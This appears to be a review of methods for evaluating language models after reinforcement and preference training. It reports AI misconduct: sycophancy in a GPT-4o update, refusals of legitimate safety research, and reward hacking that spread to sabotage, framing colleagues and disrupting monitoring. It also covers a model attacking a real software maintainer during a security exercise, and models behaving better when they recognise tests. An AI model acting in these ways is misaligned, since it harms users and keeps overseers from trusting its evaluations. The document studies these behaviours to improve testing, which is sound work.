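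After preference training, a model's stated confidence may be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, cite earlier work in which this was often the case. Evaluators should therefore say which of the two they measured.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer, for example by writing "I don't know" or asking for a missing detail. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-L$ for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only if

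$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. With no penalty, it pays whenever there is any chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain why models still hallucinate (make plausible but false statements) after post-training. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question. Their preprint mistakenly pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

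Rule-based training usually gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. If a GRPO group contains one correct answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know", the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38, so training discourages the abstention as much as each wrong answer.

The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how an accuracy score can penalise a more reliable system. The researchers had each of four leading models answer the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice and abstain when its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. The other three models also lost accuracy, so all four would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

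The *Nature* paper also cautions against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### Replies to the incentive argument

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much hallucination comes from incentives. Kalai and colleagues also trace many errors to pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

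*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their analysis includes both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing but doesn't separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest response to each is different.

Some errors may have neither cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. In a simpler example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed.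 A penalty for wrong answers may not prevent such mistakes if the model is highly confident in its answer.

The Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but objects that they would make the user experience worse. That gives a company a reason to choose a low threshold for its product, but not to leave wrong answers out of an evaluation.

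### Penalties in the prompt and in the reward

Stating the penalty in the question helps only if models respond to it. Wang and colleagues tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and the models kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering dozens of fields, the researchers also used software to withhold answers when a model's stated confidence fell below the correct threshold. This reduced all ten models' losses at high penalties, but every score stayed below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. On this test, however, the models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85.

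The four models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The two studies used different tests and models, so it isn't clear why these models were more responsive. In both studies, models abstained too little when errors were heavily penalized.

Changing the training reward has a much larger effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The table gives percentages for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult MATH problems, with some entries calculated from the others.

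| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 avoided about five wrong answers for every correct one lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for every wrong one avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a correct one does good.

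On logic puzzles, a penalty of 1 cut a smaller model's wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%, while a penalty of 20 made it abstain on every puzzle. The runs differed almost only in the penalty, so they are good evidence that the reward can cause guessing. But the prompts explicitly allowed abstention, which ordinary prompts rarely do.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that one model could be best at every threshold if the question states the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model, but it responded only weakly to the stated penalty and did not match the models trained for particular penalties. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

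### Factual questions before and after training

Tu and colleagues compared models within the same family on factual questions. They counted a question as unattempted if they could extract no answer from the response. They measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) only on questions that every model in the comparison had attempted. The question sets differ between families, so the counts are comparable only within a family.

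| Family | Model | Unattempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| | Fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| | Fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
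| DeepSeek | V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| | R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

DeepSeek-R1 left far fewer questions unattempted than V3, and was more accurate and better calibrated on the questions both models attempted. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence equals accuracy plus expected calibration error, which gives about 77% for V3 and 66% for R1. Calibration would then have improved because accuracy rose and confidence fell. But this comparison leaves out the questions only R1 attempted, on which Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy as modest.

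The 14B models also attempted many more questions, but their accuracy did not improve. Almost all of the change appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained with reinforcement learning left one more question unattempted than the fine-tuned model.

Tu and colleagues attribute R1's improvement to reinforcement learning, but comparing released models can't establish this. R1 also had supervised fine-tuning, and DeepSeek trained it from V3's pretrained base, not from the instruction-tuned V3 in the table. A change in answer format could also affect the number of unattempted questions.

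### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the publicly available versions of Tülu 3 saved after each stage of post-training. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. One asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises, have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A model that never answered would have perfect recall, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high.

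For Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved recall on most kinds of question, and RLVR then reduced it. Supervised fine-tuning also sharply reduced recall on questions with missing context.

In the benchmark's best-known result, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. The reasoning models were trained on worked solutions, so this isn't evidence about reinforcement learning. Giving one of them more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

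The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. Evaluators should score the final answer alone, since that is what many users read. The judge model that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences on the benchmark need checking.

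### When a model answers more and makes more mistakes

OpenAI's released models o4-mini and GPT-5-mini illustrate the choice between answering more questions and making fewer errors. The *Nature* paper tested both on SimpleQA without telling them how it would score their answers. The table gives percentages and the resulting scores per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 |
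|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 |

o4-mini gave 4.6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. It is the better model only if a wrong answer costs less than 4.6/56, or about a twelfth, of what a right answer is worth. That might be true for someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz who will look up every answer anyway. For someone who acts on the answers without checking, GPT-5-mini is better, though with a penalty of 1, not using either model would be better still.

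When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 98.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from answering fewer questions, not from less knowledge.

Abstaining can have a cost too. If it costs the user $S$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{L - S}{1 + L}$$

With $L = 3$ and $S = 1$, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. An evaluator rarely knows the values of $L$ and $S$ for every user, so the report should give the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers for both models. Readers can then apply their own values.

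### A narrower range of responses

Users who ask for a story, a company name or arguments about a policy may want several different responses. An evaluator can measure variety by sampling several responses to one prompt, then either counting how many differ in meaning or averaging the dissimilarity between pairs.

The preference-training objective can reduce variety even if the reward model is accurate. Suppose the starting model writes two kinds of story equally often, and one kind scores 0.3 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer that kind in only 57% of comparisons, but with $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal trained model would write it 95% of the time. If the rewards were equal, the ideal model would still write both kinds equally often, though actual training can still lose rare responses, as the falls in pass@256 showed.

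*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, is an early controlled comparison of models trained with RLHF and supervised models. The RLHF models did better on inputs unlike the training data, but their responses to the same prompt were much less varied. On some measures, their responses to different prompts were also more alike.

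Counting every difference between responses can overstate how much variety is lost in training, because many of a base model's varied responses are unusable. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) therefore measures variety only among responses that meet a quality threshold. By this measure, preference-trained models do better than base or supervised ones, though they often do worse when quality is ignored. For example, if a base model writes nine different stories in ten attempts but only four are readable, a trained model that writes six different readable stories in ten attempts offers more choice.

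On questions of opinion, a judge applying the quality threshold may reject an unfamiliar view as poor quality. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) distinguishes a collapse in a model's default responses from a loss of steerability, the model's ability to adopt another perspective when the context calls for one. A user can get around a narrow default by asking for something else, unless the model has also become harder to steer. Evaluators should therefore sample responses to both a plain prompt and prompts that request particular perspectives.

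### Instructions that training did not cover

IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following, uses requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words without commas. Developers can use the same kinds of requirements as training rewards, so a high score may reflect practice with those requirements more than a general ability to follow instructions.

IFBench tests whether instruction-following generalises, using 58 kinds of constraint that differ from those in IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and generalised poorly. According to Tu and colleagues, the study also found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can improve compliance with new constraints. Measuring that improvement requires constraints that weren't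 used in training.

IFBench still covers only what a program can check, and its creators acknowledge that some constraints seem contrived. *LIFT* (2026) notes that these constraints apply to the whole response. *LIFT*'s own benchmark adds requirements about content and requirements that apply to only part of a response, which are common in ordinary requests.

Tu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* and *When Thinking Fails*, as evidence that training for extended reasoning can weaken instruction-following, especially in longer responses. But the effect depends on the training method. In Huan and colleagues' controlled comparison, reinforcement learning on mathematics left the IFEval score almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it sharply.

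Separate averages for accuracy and compliance can hide a conflict between them. If a model solves 80% of problems and follows the instructions in 80% of its responses, it could do both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of responses. Evaluators should report that share directly, for both models and at several response lengths.

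## Flattery, refusals, cheating and recognition of tests

Training can produce behaviour that nobody intended. A reward based on users' approval can teach a model to flatter them, a penalty for unsafe answers can teach it to refuse harmless requests, and a faulty checker can teach it to cheat. These behaviours may not lower capability scores, so evaluators need to test for them separately. The results of those tests can be misleading, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

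### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

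The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Reward signals that are too weak to make a model flatter users individually can do so in combination. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.6 points above a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering reply 0.25 points higher. With any one of these signals added, the candid reply still leads by 0.35 points. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.15, and a developer who tested each signal separately would never see this.

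Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process included no evaluation of sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions and later called that decision wrong.

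The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs ratings, which had just become part of the reward. A model trained to collect approval would be expected to do well. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, in which the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality problems, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned a trial phase that users could opt into. Its account doesn't report results from retraining the model without each change, so we don't know how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused.

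### Measuring sycophancy

An evaluator can easily measure one form of sycophancy by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion from the user. Suppose a model answers 700 questions correctly when the user expresses no view, but switches to a wrong answer on 140 of them when the user suggests it. In a second neutral run, the model gives the same suggested wrong answers on 35 of the 700 because of random sampling. The user's opinion then accounts for about 105 of the switches, or 15% of the 700 questions.

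The evaluator should also have the user suggest the right answer on questions the model got wrong, because a model that ignores every suggestion would have a sycophancy rate of zero, but nobody could correct it. To compare the starting and trained models, the evaluator should use questions that both answer correctly when asked neutrally. Otherwise, the two rates would be measured on different sets of questions.

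BrokenMath, a benchmark from October 2025, applies the idea to proofs. It uses problems from 2025 mathematics contests, altered so that the statement to prove is false and then reviewed by experts. A response counts as sycophantic if it presents a proof of the false statement. GPT-5, the best model tested, did this 29% of the time. Some of these responses may be ordinary mistakes, in which the model didn't notice that the statement was false. Asking the model separately whether each statement is true would help to distinguish these mistakes from sycophancy.

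Neither design would have caught most of what went wrong with GPT-4o, because encouraging someone's anger doesn't contradict an answer key. To measure that, evaluators need longer conversations about personal decisions, and judges who consider what is good for the user rather than whether the user would enjoy the reply.

### Why refusals need two rates

A model can avoid answering harmful requests by refusing everything, so evaluators need to measure both the share of harmful requests it answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses. The refusal rate for harmless requests matters a great deal because they are much more common. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, about 95% of its refusals are mistakes.

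Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for both rates in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Asking labellers which response is safer tends to produce vague data, because labellers may prefer a curt refusal, a sympathetic one or a lecture. The researchers instead wrote short statements that are true or false of a response, for example that it contains a brief apology or that it judges the user. They then specified which statements should hold for each kind of request. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the reward is

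$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and the researchers fit the weights $w_i$ so that better responses score higher than worse ones. Refusing a harmless request incurs a penalty, so training discourages both kinds of error.

The model trained this way had an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback about safety. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the rates at which a model avoids unsafe answers and avoids needless refusals. It rewards balance between the two rates but doesn't show which is lower. A model that is always safe but refuses 15% of harmless requests scores 91.9, as does one with a rate of 91.9% on both. Evaluations should therefore report the two rates separately.

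Many refusals in 2026 come from software around the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards. In Fable 5, the version for general use, queries on some topics go to a less capable model. Anthropic wrote at the launch that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers harmful and harmless sessions together, so it isn't a false refusal rate.

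Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that their safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model. An evaluator has to test the model with this software off to measure the effects of training, and with it on to measure what users experience.

Models can also refuse legitimate professional work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests whether models sabotage AI safety research when they work as coding assistants. In an earlier round of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, citing concerns about the direction or scope of the research. In a later round, the institute found almost no refusals from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Fewer refusals also make the sabotage results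 easier to interpret, because a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it.

### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to cheat on coding tests also became misaligned in other ways. They first taught the model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through further training on invented documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where the cheats worked.

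As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When it worked on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well again in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

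Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The third suggests that the spread depends on whether the model learns to treat cheating as breaking a rule. If it does, it may become more likely to break other rules, an effect that using a permitted shortcut doesn't have.

A March 2026 reproduction used open models and tools, and programming problems with three deliberate weaknesses. Two Olmo models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the weaknesses, then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without any hint in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses afterwards, with two training runs for each model.

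| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

One test, which gives the model a chance to blame a colleague, accounted for about five sixths of the average in the first run. The two runs gave quite different results on that test, although they used the same recipe.

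The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with the weaknesses removed, as a control. The 32B model that had learned to cheat was significantly worse than its control. The evidence for the 7B model was less clear, because its control had also drifted slightly towards misconduct. Cheating doesn't explain all of the 32B model's final figure, because training on the documents had raised the average before reinforcement learning began. Two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI didn't learn to cheat from the documents, but did when the prompt described the weaknesses.

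In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B using only reinforcement learning, without invented documents, on a much wider variety of coding tasks. Both models learned many ways to cheat and used some of them in new environments. But misconduct stayed near zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, except for one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Telling a model that cheating was completely unacceptable, while still rewarding it for cheating, made no difference. Both models were capable of becoming misaligned, since they did so when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code.

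Whether cheating spreads depends on the model, the training and probably how the model first learns about the cheats, so a developer can't use Anthropic's result to assume that it will spread or the Kimi result to rule it out. After training on tasks that might have been hackable, an evaluator should test behavior in both agentic work and chat, and report each test separately because an average could obscure a 65% failure rate in one of them. The comparison should include the starting model and, if the developer can afford it, a control trained on repaired versions of the tasks. Tests in new environments with different weaknesses would show whether the model has learned a few specific cheats or a general tendency to look for them.

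### Do models recognise tests?

If a model recognises that it is being evaluated and behaves better when it does, then good behaviour in any of these tests of conduct is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. How much this matters depends on how often models recognise tests and how they behave when they do.

Measured rates of test recognition depend heavily on how the evaluator looks for it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated security exercises for UK AISI. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may prompt the suspicion, so the 45% may include runs in which the model hadn't suspected a test until it was asked.

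Anthropic also looks for recognition of tests in models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigating model with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects recognition of a test with a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

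These figures support the claim that recognition of tests is common and rising, at least in Anthropic's audits. But as the objection in the essay's title implies, they don't measure how recognition affects a model's choices. Recognition could make those choices better or worse, and cheema finds little or no estimate of which, or by how much.

### Does recognition improve behaviour?

Järviniemi and colleagues began their investigation after an incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 was attempting a security exercise for UK AISI. The exercise required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting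 incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

To find out how common such conduct is, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models several times on each. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning when they stopped before doing so.

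| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
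| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore don't attribute the drop to better alignment, since the models may have attacked less because they suspected a test. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is also doubtful evidence of alignment, because if obstacles usually stopped it, a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked.

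Some direct evidence indicates that recognizing a test restrains models. UK AISI researchers read transcripts and found that a model generally didn't attack when it suspected an alignment test. In the March 2026 reproduction, models that had learned to cheat misbehaved less when told they were being evaluated than when asked to behave well, though that experiment covered only two models and small samples.

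But a model can also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish *evaluation awareness*, the belief that someone is testing the model's conduct, from *simulation awareness*, the belief that the surroundings are artificial. Evaluation awareness may make misconduct look rarer than it is, while simulation awareness may make it look more common. GPT-6 Astra's attacks went beyond its instructions, but it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would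 attack in real use.

A model can also use the belief that it is in a simulation as an excuse. To study this, the researchers replayed the July incident from just before the attack. Long tasks exceed the text a model can process at once, so it periodically writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model resume, while another model made up the responses to its commands so that nothing reached the internet.

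With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers interrupted it to ask, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced attacks to 3 in 25 runs. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. In 90% of responses it cited a file for an AI coding tool in the project, but human developers' projects commonly contain such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found, from any model, pointed towards a simulation.

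Most of the other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Their answers and conduct differed less when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. A questionnaire about right and wrong would therefore have made these models look much better than their conduct justified.

### How much weaker the evidence becomes

Suppose a model recognises a share $w$ of test runs, and misbehaves at rate $m_r$ in those and $m_u$ in the rest. The evaluator measures

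$$m = w\,m_r + (1-w)\,m_u$$

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, its rate of misbehaviour in unrecognised situations is $m_u = m/(1-w)$, where $m$ is the measured rate and $w$ is the share of test runs it recognises. A measured rate of 1% would then mean a rate of 2% in unrecognised situations if the model recognised half the runs, and 10% if it recognised nine tenths.

A perfect score on a misconduct test is weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. If a model shows no misconduct in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its misconduct rate is about 1%. But if it recognised 270 of those runs as tests, only the other 30 carry much information about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the limit for that behaviour rises to about 10%. Even 10% may be too low, because models may recognise the most tempting scenarios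 most easily, which would leave only mild ones among the 30.

The problem is worse when evaluators compare a model before and after training. Suppose both versions misbehave in 10% of the runs they don't recognise as tests, and never in the runs they do. If training raises the share of runs recognised as tests from 10% to 80%, measured misconduct falls from 9% to 2%, even though the model behaves no better in real use.

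A model that misbehaves in a test because it believes the setting is artificial might also misbehave in real use, since models sometimes form the same belief there. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes a simulation.

### Realistic settings, replays and internal signals

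The most obvious remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. UK AISI's sabotage tests imitate a coding agent deployed inside an AI company. In the first round, UK AISI found no sabotage by three Anthropic models, but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. In this work, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, but both could distinguish the tests from real use, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it.

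In the later round, UK AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. Because the test starts a model in the middle of misconduct, it can reveal failures that the model might rarely begin by itself, but the 7% doesn't estimate how often Mythos Preview would sabotage anything in ordinary work.

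Replays of real use are realistic because they start from events that happened. Once the model does something that differs from the recording, however, the responses it receives have to be invented, and a capable model may notice. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay analysis because the model so often recognised the simulation. Replays also cover only the kinds of situation that developers have already recorded.

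Developers can also search records of what models have done, without imitating real use. After its first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of its four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Such a search can find harm only after it has happened, and a model's reasoning can mislead the reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's routine monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

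Incidents can still change a judgement that tests had supported. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

Researchers can use interpretability to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic's 43% was measured this way, though it relies on a judge's reading of internal signals, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement without access to the model. An intervention would be more informative than another prevalence rate. If a developer suppresses the internal signal associated with being tested and misconduct rises, the model was probably behaving better because it recognized the test. Suppressing the signal might also disturb the model's caution or general competence, so the developer would need to suppress unrelated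 signals of similar strength for comparison and check that the model can still do the task.

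## Putting an evaluation suite together

An evaluator needs a set of tests, because no single test can show what reinforcement learning has done to a model. The evaluator also needs to decide what order to run them in and what to report. Two groups of researchers have published protocols for evaluating models after rule-based training.

### Two published protocols

Tu and colleagues propose five practices: matching sampling budgets, disclosing variance, tracking calibration and abstention, testing how robust any judge model is, and auditing for contamination. Gupta and Joshi compiled a longer list from their review and tied each item to the studies that motivated it. In the table, entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and a dash means the protocol has no such item.

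| Subject | Tu and colleagues | Gupta and Joshi |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Same number of answers from both models; accuracy plotted against $k$ | pass@k alongside pass@1 |
| Variation | At least three seeds, with 95% intervals; sampling and hardware settings | Seeds or variance; final and best checkpoints |
| Confidence | Calibration error, entropy, refusal rates | No reliance on entropy as a sign of healthy training |
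| Judges and checkers | Judge's robustness to reworded prompts and deliberate attacks | Checker's version, extractor settings, and error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training |
| Independent reward | – | A trusted reward recorded beside the training reward |
| Contamination | Search for overlapping text; partial-question test; a clean test set | Tests newer than the model's training data; a contamination probe |
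| Controls | – | Random and format rewards; more than one model family |
| Breakdown | – | Results by problem and by category |

The two protocols treat entropy differently. Entropy falls when a model becomes more confident in its answers, whether they are right or wrong, so a sudden drop calls for investigation but is not a result in itself. The term "seeds" is also ambiguous. Gupta and Joshi list seeds under training, whereas Tu and colleagues' three seeds could be three rounds of sampling from one trained model.

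Gupta and Joshi's extra items respond to specific weaknesses in the research. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so they want results from other model families. They also want results broken down by problem because averages can hide losses. In one study, models that graded themselves lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% more, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

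Neither protocol covers how preference-trained models behave. Gupta and Joshi mostly leave learned preference models out of their review. Tu and colleagues write that their protocol "applies unchanged beyond RLVR", including to RLHF. But an evaluator could have applied all five practices to the April 2025 update to GPT-4o without discovering that it flattered people. None of the five compares users' approval with correctness, accounts for response length, or separates refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones. Tu and colleagues also recommend testing models with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safety training), but not as one of the five practices.

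Both protocols also omit a search for the starting model's best prompt.

### Recording how the test was run

Other frameworks from 2026 cover details of the test that readers can't work out from a score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for studies that test off-the-shelf models. It covers the exact model version, date, access level, reasoning mode and effort, and any tools the model could use.

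Even specialists can get these settings wrong. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests Anthropic's models by attacking them, found an error in its own results for earlier system cards. A default setting had changed, so the model could reason before answering in some runs labelled "without thinking".

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds questions about selective reporting, such as whether evaluators tested earlier versions without publishing the results, and whether the published results come from the released version. Without these questions, a developer could describe its sampling settings accurately but publish only the best result from ten versions.

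Testing for format habits requires a separate experimental design. Chang and colleagues pair each format rewarded in training with each format requested in the prompt. Two formats give four combinations, and all the trained models start from the same model.

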